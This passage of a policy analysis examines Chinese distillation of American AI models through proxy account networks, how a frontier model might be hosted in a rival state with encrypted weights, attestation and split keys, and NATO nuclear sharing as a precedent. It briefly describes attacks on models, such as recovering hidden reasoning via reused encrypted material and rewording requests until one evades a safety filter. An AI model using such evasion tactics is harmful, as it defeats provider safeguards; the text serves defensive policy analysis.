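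OpenAI's account of July overlaps with Anthropic's in that both describe attempts to recover hidden reasoning by reusing encrypted material from another conversation, and both connect the method to Moonshot. Independent researchers had shown that such attacks worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they did not identify who had exploited the weakness. OpenAI's numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's. The company logged 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and Tom's Hardware notes that it did not disclose how many requests succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the activity only as "consistent with" distillation.

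Chinese documents provide the best evidence that doesn't depend on an American AI company. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from research into industry. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that Chinese researchers are similarly open in their papers about imitating the way Western models reason.

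These papers establish that Chinese developers distil American models, and some developers acknowledge it in print. But the 10,750 examples reported are far fewer than the 151 million exchanges alleged, and the papers contain no evidence about stolen credit cards. The only evidence for the alleged scale and fraud is still the providers' own statements.

The allegation that Beijing knew about the campaigns is weaker. The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of them. Reuters found that official documents encourage distillation to put cheap AI into factories, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

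### Core strategy or useful shortcut?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development work. An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

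The amount of data a developer collected is a poor guide to how much it mattered. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them by February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had about 20 billion. He thought the Chinese companies' data could meaningfully improve a model but did not consider it crucial, partly because a developer has to do large-scale reinforcement learning on its own model's attempts.

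DeepSeek had already shown that a developer can train a model to reason without copying another model's reasoning. Alongside R1, it trained a version from the base model using only reinforcement learning. This version reasoned well but wrote untidily, sometimes mixing languages. American developers, who have no stronger model to copy, pay human experts to write out solutions in fields such as medicine and law. Chinese companies could hire experts too, though that would be slower and more expensive. Losing access to American models would therefore hurt them but probably wouldn't stop them.

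The argument that distillation helps Chinese developers a great deal starts from China's shortage of chips. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, according to Hindustan Times, and distillation lets a rival get some of the results without running the experiments. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, estimates that China's lag of perhaps three to six months could almost double without distillation, which would be a serious setback in a close race. But Chinese developers would still be within a year of the frontier, so they can hardly owe most of their ability to distillation.

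The timing also doesn't fit the agencies' theory well. On the approximate capability scores that SCSP plots, the gap shrank most before January 2025 and then widened during 2025, even though the campaigns the agencies describe continued through that year. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so they may have started earlier and had some effect on the earlier narrowing. SCSP warns that such scores can't separate Chinese engineering from copying. On present evidence, calling distillation "core" is an overstatement. It looks more like a valuable way for companies short of chips to save computing power.

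### What data would settle it

The cleanest test of how much the American answers helped would be to train the same base model twice with equal computing power, once with those answers and once without, and compare the results on problems neither version had seen. Only the Chinese developers could run this test on their own models. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its September report did not include scores. Independent reviewers could at least count the exchanges in Anthropic's logs that contained complete solutions. If an agreement ever gave inspectors access to a Chinese developer's training data, those exchanges could be compared with it.

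ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may provide a rougher test. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff to stop distilling other companies' models. The Chinese technology site LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would let the company keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leaders. The Information reported another motive, which was to avoid angering the White House. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. If its models keep slipping relative to those of Moonshot and Alibaba over the next year, that would support the agencies' claims. The comparison will be inexact because ByteDance has other income and can afford to offer weaker models for a while.

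Anthropic's defences may provide another test of how much distillation matters. In October the company said that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of five to seven per cent of its revenue. If those numbers hold and Chinese models keep pace anyway, distillation from Claude can't have mattered much. But the developers could switch to another provider, as the report about GPT-6 Astra suggests they have. A fair test would need counts of the data distillers collected from all the large American providers over the same months.

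Resemblance between models is much weaker evidence. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but they could have learned to do so from the many chatbot answers on the web. DeepSeek's account of its own data implies much the same.

### The market in proxy access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so developers gained access through proxy services, which American officials and companies call "transfer stations". A proxy service opens accounts abroad with false identities, stolen cards or stolen API keys, and passes its customers' requests through them so that the requests appear to come from a user in Singapore or Japan. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' ordinary requests. The agencies say some companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their developers, or go through cloud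 companies and resellers that hide the customer's details.

Banning accounts slows this trade but does not end it. Anthropic says Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 false accounts, then quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic closed the first. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic also shut down a platform that gave Chinese-style proxy access to life-science researchers, including some at military institutions, in countries Anthropic does not serve. The platform's operator was back within days.

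Some proxy services also save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to AI developers, and SenseTime bought transcripts from such vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore obtain a frontier model's answers without sending it requests, and the provider will see only ordinary users.

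These arrangements also expose Chinese secrets. Moonshot passed Claude a request from a user whom Anthropic assessed as probably having links to the Chinese military. The user, who believed Kimi was doing the analysis, had uploaded surveillance records of one person, taken from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites. DeepSeek also forwarded to Claude working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic described both cases in a public report.

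### What an official offer would add

A leader deciding whether to offer API access should compare the leakage it would cause with the leakage that already occurs. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges over three months average about 1.6 million a day, with a peak of nearly three million. The imaginary government of 100,000 officials in the previous section would receive two million a day. If Anthropic's count is roughly right, one banned company was already receiving a similar volume. Official access to the same models might add little leakage, and the leader would gain declared accounts and a government it could hold responsible.

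That reasoning applies only to models the public can already use. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it supplies only to selected partners. Zhipu's retreat from Fable 5 also suggests that strong safeguards can protect a particular skill. Offering a rival Mythos for network defence would give it answers that do not seem to be for sale on the proxy market. If Anthropic's new measures keep working, offering even its public models would reopen a channel the company had mostly closed.

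The leader could ask Beijing to close the proxy services itself as one condition of sharing its models. What Chinese officials said in Chengdu gives some basis for this. Chinese developers have also asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to The Straits Times. But to enforce such a promise, the two governments would need a way to check the counts without relying on Anthropic's or Alibaba's word.

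## Can a model run on a rival's soil without the rival taking the weights?

In a hosted deployment, the model runs inside the recipient's territory. Companies already sell such installations to banks and friendly governments, and the hardware that protects the weights should stop an ordinary customer from copying them. A rival state would be much harder to stop because it would own the building, could set one machine aside to study for years, and would need to succeed only once.

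### Four ways to put a model in another country

A provider can run a data centre abroad itself or rent space in one. In 2025 OpenAI set up OpenAI for Countries to help governments build data centres in their own countries, in coordination with the US government. The first pilot was in the United Arab Emirates (Fortune, 2025). By early November 2026 the company had signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). In Sydney, OpenAI intends to be one of the first customers of a computing campus on a site belonging to the operator NEXTDC. In centres like these the provider would normally keep the weights, the keys and the logs, as it does when it sells API access from home. The host country gets legal authority over the building and the people who work in it.

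These projects depend on business conditions. OpenAI announced that Stargate UK would let its models run on British computers for uses where jurisdiction matters. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 because of energy prices and regulation, and that a week later Microsoft took over capacity in Norway that OpenAI had planned to rent. A state that had slowed its own AI programme in exchange for a hosted model would need a firmer commitment.

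In the second arrangement, a company in the host country runs the provider's software for local customers. For example, Proximus Luxembourg is combining Microsoft's cloud software with its own service (Phillips, 2026, *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*). The local operator has the machines but doesn't necessarily have access to the model's weights. In the division of roles described in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner supplies encrypted weights, a separate authority releases the key, and the operator runs the machines but can't read the weights or the key.

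A disconnected installation goes further, because it works with no link to the provider. Since February 2026 Microsoft has let what it calls qualified customers run large models this way on their own hardware. In the announcement, Phillips promises them complete control of their data and hardware but doesn't specify who holds the keys to the weights. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, sells Google's Gemini in a similar form on a single server with eight Nvidia chips, and either Cirrascale or the customer owns the server. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the model exists only in the machine's working memory and is erased when the power goes off. He said that if someone tampers with the server, it shuts down and records a marker, and the customer has to send it back. To get a newer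 model, the customer either reconnects the server briefly over a private line or swaps it for another.

The fourth arrangement relies on law. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, in rooms that Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonian consent. Estonia controls the data, keys and logs in this "data embassy". In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law that would let foreign governments run data centres in the kingdom under their own laws. A leading power could similarly set up a data embassy in a rival's capital and run a model there with its own staff.

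| | Weights | Keys | Logs | Control of the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-run centre abroad | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider or landlord, under the host's law |
| National operator | Encrypted, on the operator's machines | Provider or a separate authority | Operator or its customers | Operator |
| Disconnected installation | Encrypted, on the customer's machines | Depends on the product | Customer | Customer |
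| Embassy-like site | Leading power | Leading power | Leading power, unless the design hides the requests | Leading power, for as long as the host respects its status |

All the customers named so far are partners of the United States or companies in partner countries. Early users of Google's version included three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. A Singaporean agency that broke into a Google server would risk its relations with Google and Washington for a model it can already use. So the lack of known thefts from these installations is weak evidence about what China would do with one.

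Providers have been cautious even with friendly customers. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic let customers install its latest models on their own premises, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. Driggers says his customers get the full Gemini, but the documentation for Google's internet-connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the company's lighter models.

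### From encrypted file to answer

The technical safeguard for the weights combines encryption with attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of what it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design.

1. The provider encrypts the weights and ships the encrypted file. The recipient can store it on an ordinary disk, because it is useless without the key.
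2. The recipient's machine starts an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the machine's own operating system cannot read. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key, and the enclave sends it to the provider's key server.
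4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version that both sides approved. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Anyone who intercepts that message can't open it, because the private key never leaves the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins answering requests.

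A leader that wanted to be able to end the service would add an expiry, so that the enclave would erase the key and the decrypted weights unless it obtained a renewal by a set time. Google already sells something similar. In its connected version, the customer buys a certified server and a Google technician installs the software. According to Google Cloud, the server must stay in constant contact with Google. If contact is lost for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the part of the machine that runs the model shuts down until contact resumes.

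A key that expires after half an hour would be far too short for a rival government, because a ship's anchor could damage an undersea cable, which would prevent renewal and stop the customs service. A 90-day key would give ministries up to three months to prepare for a cut-off, and the leading power would have to wait just as long for its threat to take effect. The enclave's protected hardware would also have to keep time itself, because if it relied on the recipient's computer, the recipient could set the date back to delay the expiry.

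The same lock can hold safeguards in place. If a filter against dangerous requests is part of the fingerprinted software, removing it changes the fingerprint, and the key server won't release the key. Someone could still try hundreds of wordings until one got past the filter, and a provider that couldn't see the requests wouldn't notice. The two sides could agree to have the enclave report only the number of requests it blocked.

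Distillation becomes harder to detect for the same reason. The leader could have the enclave cap daily answers, but this would work no better against a whole government than an API rate limit does.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone involved be able to read the source code of the enclave's software, and that the code always compile to exactly the same program. Each side can then build the program separately and check that its copy matches the one on the machine, rather than taking the software on trust. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, with the right settings, a model runs almost as fast in protected mode as outside it, so speed isn't a serious obstacle.

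### Splitting the key

In the arrangement described so far, the leader alone decides whether to renew. Cryptography allows other arrangements, because a key can be split into shares that reveal it only when a chosen number are combined. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line.

Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone picks a random slope, such as 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The leader receives the point (1, 10), the recipient (2, 13) and a third party (3, 16). Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, 7, where it crosses the vertical axis. A party with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems apply the same principle with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around. To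 require more shares, such as three out of five, they use a curve instead of a line.

Splitting control of the key between the leader and the recipient alone would achieve little. Both shares would be needed, so the recipient would gain only the power to stop the service, which it already has because it can unplug the machines. Adding a third shareholder would change more if any two of the three shares were enough, because the recipient and the third party could then renew the key over the leader's objection. The leader could no longer end the service alone, whether out of anger or because of someone else's conduct, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. It would have to persuade the third party that the recipient had broken the agreement.

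That arrangement is dangerous if the shares belong to the key that decrypts the weights. The recipient would hold one share and need only one more, which it might steal or buy from the third party, to decrypt the file on its own disk, outside the enclave. A safer design would split the permission to renew instead. Only an approved enclave would receive the decryption key, and it would keep running as long as two of the three parties signed each renewal. If the recipient stole a second share, it could prolong the service but still couldn't read the weights.

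The third party might be a neutral government, such as Switzerland or Singapore, or an international agency. It would need engineers who could check attestations independently, and it would have to protect its share from both sides' intelligence services. The nearest commercial equivalent is the separate key-release authority in NVIDIA's scheme, which by default has no administrative access to the machines. NVIDIA designed it for companies that distrust each other's staff, a much milder problem than distrust between rival states. Governments have long experience of dividing control over nuclear weapons on an ally's territory, but those arrangements are physical and political as well as technical.

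However the parties divide the key, it controls only whether the protected copy of the model runs. The leader cannot use it to control a copy that the recipient has already extracted.

### Stealing a terabyte

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 22 hours over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, or in about 93 days at one megabit a second.

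One of the simplest defences relies on that difference. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes hardware that physically limits how much data can leave the room where the weights are. A hacker who had defeated every other protection would still have to send the weights out slowly, which gives the defenders time to notice.

The defence works only if the useful answers are much smaller than the model, and text usually is. The imaginary government of 100,000 officials in an earlier section received two million answers a day. At 500 tokens per answer and about four bytes per token, that is four gigabytes a day, or roughly 0.4 megabits a second on average. A limit of one megabit a second would be more than enough, except perhaps at busy hours. If the answers ran to 5,000 tokens each, the officials would need about 3.7 megabits a second, and a thief could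 copy the weights over a line of that capacity in only 25 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to shrink the outgoing traffic, such as removing the model's reasoning before the answer leaves the room.

Such a limit gives little protection when the host owns the building, because it restricts only what leaves by cable and the host can physically remove a drive. Google's certified server has six 15.36-terabyte drives for the part of the machine that runs the model. A single drive could hold fifteen copies of the file in this example and fit in an agent's coat pocket. The file would be encrypted, though, so the agent would also need the key or a way to read the weights from the memory of a running machine. Security in a rival's building therefore depends on whether the chip can prevent its owner from reading the key or the weights.

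The outbound limit would still help against anyone trying to steal the weights over the network, such as a third country's hackers. The recipient has some reason to help stop them, because the model gives it less of an advantage if others have it too.

### What the security levels assume

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights according to the attackers that each should probably stop.

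| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and dishonest employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A frontier model hosted in Beijing would need the highest security level, SL5. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker that SL5 is meant to stop as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. China could probably mount such an attack and would have an obvious reason to try.

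Companies were far from this standard in September 2024, when Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that none of them met even SL3. Security has had far more attention in the two years since, but the task force behind the SL5 draft still aims only to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years.

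RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic, concluding that a centre built only to run finished models could reach SL5 with proven technology. The design separates the system into isolated parts, uses links that physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. The two assessments are compatible because they consider different facilities. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect a laboratory where researchers train models and constantly change the software. RAND's centre would run fixed software with few connections, which is much easier to defend and closer to what a hosted deployment requires.

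But RAND's design also restricts physical access, and the SL5 draft calls for guarded entrances, shielded equipment racks and a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone. Both are designed for sites where the defender chooses the guards, whereas in an ordinary hosted deployment the rival would choose them. If a Chinese ministry housed the machines, two Chinese officials could satisfy the two-person rule by entering together.

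### Can the chip protect itself?

Without those outer layers, the leader would depend on confidential computing alone, and its suppliers don't promise enough protection for that. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against physical attack, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that commercial suppliers generally exclude such attacks from what their products protect against. The standard also notes that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the protection of a separate processor, so defenders have to protect both the chip and that processor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that suppliers exclude physical attack because manufacturers built enclaves to keep out other software on the same machine, and have tended to give up physical resistance to make protected computing fast. The buyer is expected to rely on the cloud company for physical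 security.

NVIDIA has every commercial reason to claim that its technology protects a model from people with physical access to the hardware, if it can, so its refusal to do so deserves more weight than two more reassuring accounts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* includes physical access among the threats that the technology addresses, but it is a study of speed. VentureBeat's article on Cirrascale's server claims that even possession of the machine would not give anyone the model, but it largely follows the account of a company that sells the product. Academic researchers have also published weaknesses in several manufacturers' protected hardware, some of which require physical access to exploit.

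According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's criteria, models that need SL4 or SL5 should run in enclaves protected against physical attack. The ordinary commercial products therefore fall short of the security needed in a rival's building. They may well be good enough for a bank, whose employees are unlikely to mount a long physical attack on a server.

Better hardware is possible. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect their computing cores and memory wherever the weights are unencrypted, detect attempts to open them, and perhaps then erase their secrets. They warn that these features take years to develop and that a buyer has to press for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. Even then, the leader would be relying on the assumption that no laboratory in the rival's country could defeat these protections during the model's useful life.

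It also matters who makes the chip, because an attestation is only as reliable as the manufacturer's signature on it. Ascend-CC, one of the promising designs that Thiergart and colleagues cite, was created for Huawei's Ascend chips, but Washington would have no reason to trust a signature whose secret key a Chinese company could copy. If the chips were American, Washington could trust the signature, but Beijing would have to trust that the chips contained no hidden way of reporting its requests. The United States would also have to reverse its current policy and let advanced chips into China.

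The provider also has to protect every machine for as long as the weights are worth stealing, while the recipient needs to succeed only once to get a copy that never expires. If the recipient kept quiet and carried on using the official service, the leader might never find out. Inspectors could reduce this risk by numbering and sealing the machines, visiting at short notice, and taking some of them home for examination. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that this work would be easier with a small number of sites. Such checks couldn't undo a theft, but they might reveal one and so discourage the recipient from trying, especially if it wanted the next model too.

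On present evidence, a leader that places a frontier model's weights in a capable rival's building should plan on losing them. It can't know how long that would take. The rival might take them within months, or might fail for the whole two years that the model matters.

### Would an embassy solve it?

An embassy-like site would restore some of the missing layers of security. The leading power's guards would control entry, so a centre on RAND's pattern becomes at least conceivable. The host would still surround the site, supply its electricity and have the strongest intelligence presence in the city. It could also ignore the law, as Iran did when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and the government let them stay.

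*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) raises a similar worry about American data centres in the Gulf, as part of the case for strict controls. Physical access would make it easier for the host state to steal weights, and the government might seize the building if it thought a major breakthrough was close, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. For an embassy site, the danger would be greatest in the very crisis that the agreement was meant to prevent. The staff would need to destroy the keys and clear the machines' memory before soldiers could get in. That is easier than resisting a patient attack in a laboratory, because the defences have to hold for only a few minutes.

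This extra security would reduce the recipient's privacy. If the leader's people ran the room, they could attack the chips to read the requests, and the hardware would be no better at stopping them than at stopping the host. Having guards from both countries watch each other and the machines might be fairer to both. Putting the machines in a neutral country might also be fairer, but the recipient's requests would then have to travel abroad after all.

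### What the recipient gets

Keeping a locked machine in its own building would give the recipient some of the confidentiality and continuity that API access lacks. If the key lasted 90 days and a third party could approve renewals, a tax authority could plan around the model with some confidence. Even rich partners face limits on their sovereignty. "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get," Kiril Evtimov, the chief technology officer of the Emirati AI company G42, told a panel in 2025, according to Fortune.

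Much of the rest would depend on trust. Chinese engineers could read the enclave's source code and compile it to check that the program didn't send their requests to Washington, but they couldn't inspect the weights. They could examine the chips, but a well-made malicious circuit would be hard to find among a modern chip's billions of components. NVIDIA says its design doesn't cover malicious software from the model's supplier or a dishonest administrator at the key-release authority, and Beijing would worry about both.

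The recipient would also have to guard the line that carries attestations out and keys in, because someone could hide secrets in the attestations. If each attestation takes ten kilobytes and the machine sends one every half hour, the total is 480 kilobytes a day, about the size of an 80,000-word novel. Most of an attestation's content is fixed, so far less than that could be smuggled out, but a security officer would still want to inspect every message. If each key lasted 90 days, one message a quarter might be enough, and a clerk could carry it across on a disk after his superiors had read it.

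## What does NATO nuclear sharing show about split custody?

Under an arrangement known as nuclear sharing, the United States has kept some of its nuclear weapons on other countries' territory under divided control for about seventy years. American troops guard the bombs, and the ally supplies the base, the aircraft and the crews. In a war, pilots from several European NATO members would drop the American bombs from their own aircraft. This is the longest test so far of whether an owner can keep control of something dangerous on someone else's property.

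### Who holds the bombs today

The weapon is the B61, a bomb that falls or glides to its target without an engine. The United States finished moving a modernised version, the B61-12, to its forward bases in 2024, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*. At most bases the bombs sit in vaults that sink into the concrete floor of an aircraft shelter and hold up to four each. The most detailed public estimates come from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*:

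| Base | Estimated bombs, 2023 | Whose aircraft would carry them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgium's |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | The Netherlands' |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | Germany's |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italy's |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | The United States' |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | The United States' |

The total has changed little since. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, now estimates that there are 100 to 120 bombs at six or seven bases in five or six countries. The uncertain case is Britain. The Aviationist's *Discussions Ongoing to Expand US Nuclear Presence Europe* (2026) counts it as the sixth host and describes the return of American bombs to the Lakenheath air base as almost certain. The Federation has reason to be more careful, because satellite images show a new security fence around only ten of the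 base's shelters, and that work is expected to last until October 2029, according to one American budget document. Britain also plans to buy twelve F-35A aircraft and have its own air force take part in nuclear sharing from the early 2030s.

Several agreements govern each deployment. One covers the exchange of secret nuclear information, another covers storage, custody and release, and a third, between the two air forces, sets detailed procedures. A hosted AI model would need similar agreements, because a promise to "share control" would leave technicians without instructions for problems such as a key that fails to arrive.

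Formally, using a bomb requires approval from NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues find it unclear why the prime minister would have to authorise the release of American bombs, and they doubt that such wide consultation would work in a real war. In 1962 the United States promised to consult its allies only "if time permitted". The only step that nobody can skip is the president's order, after which the American squadron at the base would hand the bomb to the host country's air force.

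A host can veto its own part in a nuclear attack by refusing to fly, but it has much less say over the rest, because about half of the bombs are meant for American aircraft, according to the estimates in the table. Similarly, the recipient of a hosted model could switch off its own machines but would have no say over what the leader did with the same model at home.

### Thor's two keys

An early form of divided control used two physical keys. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated sixty American Thor missiles with American warheads from bases in England. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could use the missiles for a nuclear strike without the other.

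Britain's key could only prevent a launch, but it was still worth having because the government could tell voters that no Thor would be launched from British soil without its consent. The American key gave weaker protection than it appeared to, because the British outnumbered the Americans at every site and could have taken the key from the officer who carried it. Washington could accept this risk because Britain was its closest ally and already had nuclear bombs.

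### What the congressmen found in 1960

In other countries even this much control was missing. Under the rules NATO adopted in December 1957, American custodians were to stay with the warheads at all times, and warheads and launchers were to remain apart until the United States released them. But NATO also feared a surprise attack, so it kept some allied aircraft ready to take off within minutes, with their bombs already attached.

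Late in 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised American nuclear programmes for Congress, inspected more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist who went with them, later recalled fighters with German markings, carrying American bombs and guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned President John F. Kennedy that the custody system was "fictional". In some cases, allies could have used the weapons without American consent. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, OpEdNews' reprint of a collection of declassified documents, the committee even wondered whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied aircraft.

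Commanders had made a series of sensible-looking choices to save time, and these left the rule with little practical effect, though nobody had decided to give the allies control. The Defense Department had also made some agreements with allies outside the legal channels without telling Congress, which helps explain why it took a visit by outsiders to bring the problem to the president's attention.

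### Kennedy's order and the permissive action link

Agnew and a colleague, John Foster, had been looking into a technical remedy for the committee since 1960. That year Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons, developed what became known as the permissive action link, or PAL. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to allied forces until there were plans to install PALs. One stated purpose was to prevent "an Ally seizing a weapon".

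On 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks on every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those in American hands, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). This was the broadest of five options from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who estimated that it would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The cheapest option covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the allied aircraft on alert.

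A permissive action link (PAL) is a switch inside the weapon that breaks the arming circuit until someone enters the correct code. In an early version, two custodians connected a decoder by cable and entered a four-digit code, of which each man knew only half. Some older bombs couldn't be fitted with the switch at first. For these, Wiesner proposed a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, which the bomb needed to work, and a safe that would destroy the plugs stored inside if anyone forced it open. The PAL mattered most because the code could stay at a distant headquarters, so an ally could have the bomb under the wing of its aircraft and still be unable to set it off.

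Wiesner listed four things such a lock might do, in order of difficulty: stop a single deranged soldier, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by troops in a crisis or battle, and make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. He thought the available equipment would probably stop the deranged soldier and certainly deter unauthorised use by troops. He left the legal question to others. He wrote that the fourth aim was out of reach until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

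At thirty seconds per attempt, and with no limit on attempts, a thief could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about three and a half days. Modern permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, use six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher who has collected the public evidence on PALs, quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. But a state with a laboratory and plenty of time could instead take the bomb apart and use the plutonium or uranium in a weapon of its own. Against a determined government, the lock can do little more than give the owner time to recover or destroy the bomb.

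The lock's protection also depends on who has the code. Wiesner saw it as an advantage of the plan that the code could always be given to the American officer on the spot, which would bring back the readiness and the looser control of 1962. Kristensen and colleagues repeat a well-known claim by Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, that for about fifteen years the code was an open secret, "00000000". In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) objects that Blair confused PALs with a different kind of control system. Blair served with missiles in the United States, so his story is poor evidence about the bombs in Europe. Still, as a warning that busy organisations undermine locks that slow them down, it fits what the congressmen saw on the runways.

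### Is a shared bomb a transferred bomb?

The United States holds that nuclear sharing complies with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, though the treaty seems at first sight to forbid it. Article I bars states with nuclear weapons from transferring them, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly. Article II bars states without them from receiving either. The American position is that a bomb stored in Belgium has not been transferred as long as it is in an American vault under American guard. The United States would hand it over only after a decision to go to war, when, on this view, the treaty would no longer apply.

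The drafting history supports Washington's position. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the two articles together, and in 1966 Soviet negotiators made clear that they did not object to NATO's consultation and planning. They wanted to keep West Germany from gaining control of nuclear weapons, and the Americans assured them that the United States would never give up its veto. The text gives Washington less support because it contains no exception for war. Critics also argue that a country that trains its pilots every year to drop American bombs has already accepted a kind of indirect control.

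Russia has accused NATO of violating both articles for more than a decade. In March 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that he would place nuclear weapons in Belarus, and defended the plan by saying the Americans had done the same for decades. He said it would break no obligation, which is hard to reconcile with Russia's earlier accusations. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a storage site in Belarus now appears close to completion. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, has called the weapons "our weapons" and claimed a veto over their use, but Moscow is extremely unlikely to let him launch one.

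On balance, NATO has the better legal case for peacetime but a weak one for the moment of handover. Any agreement against spreading dangerous AI models would also face the difficulty of defining when a transfer occurs. Encrypted weights in a foreign building might count as transferred when the machine arrives, when the provider releases the key, or only if the host becomes able to copy them. The drafters would have to specify which definition applies, because otherwise each government would decide for itself.

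### West Germany and France

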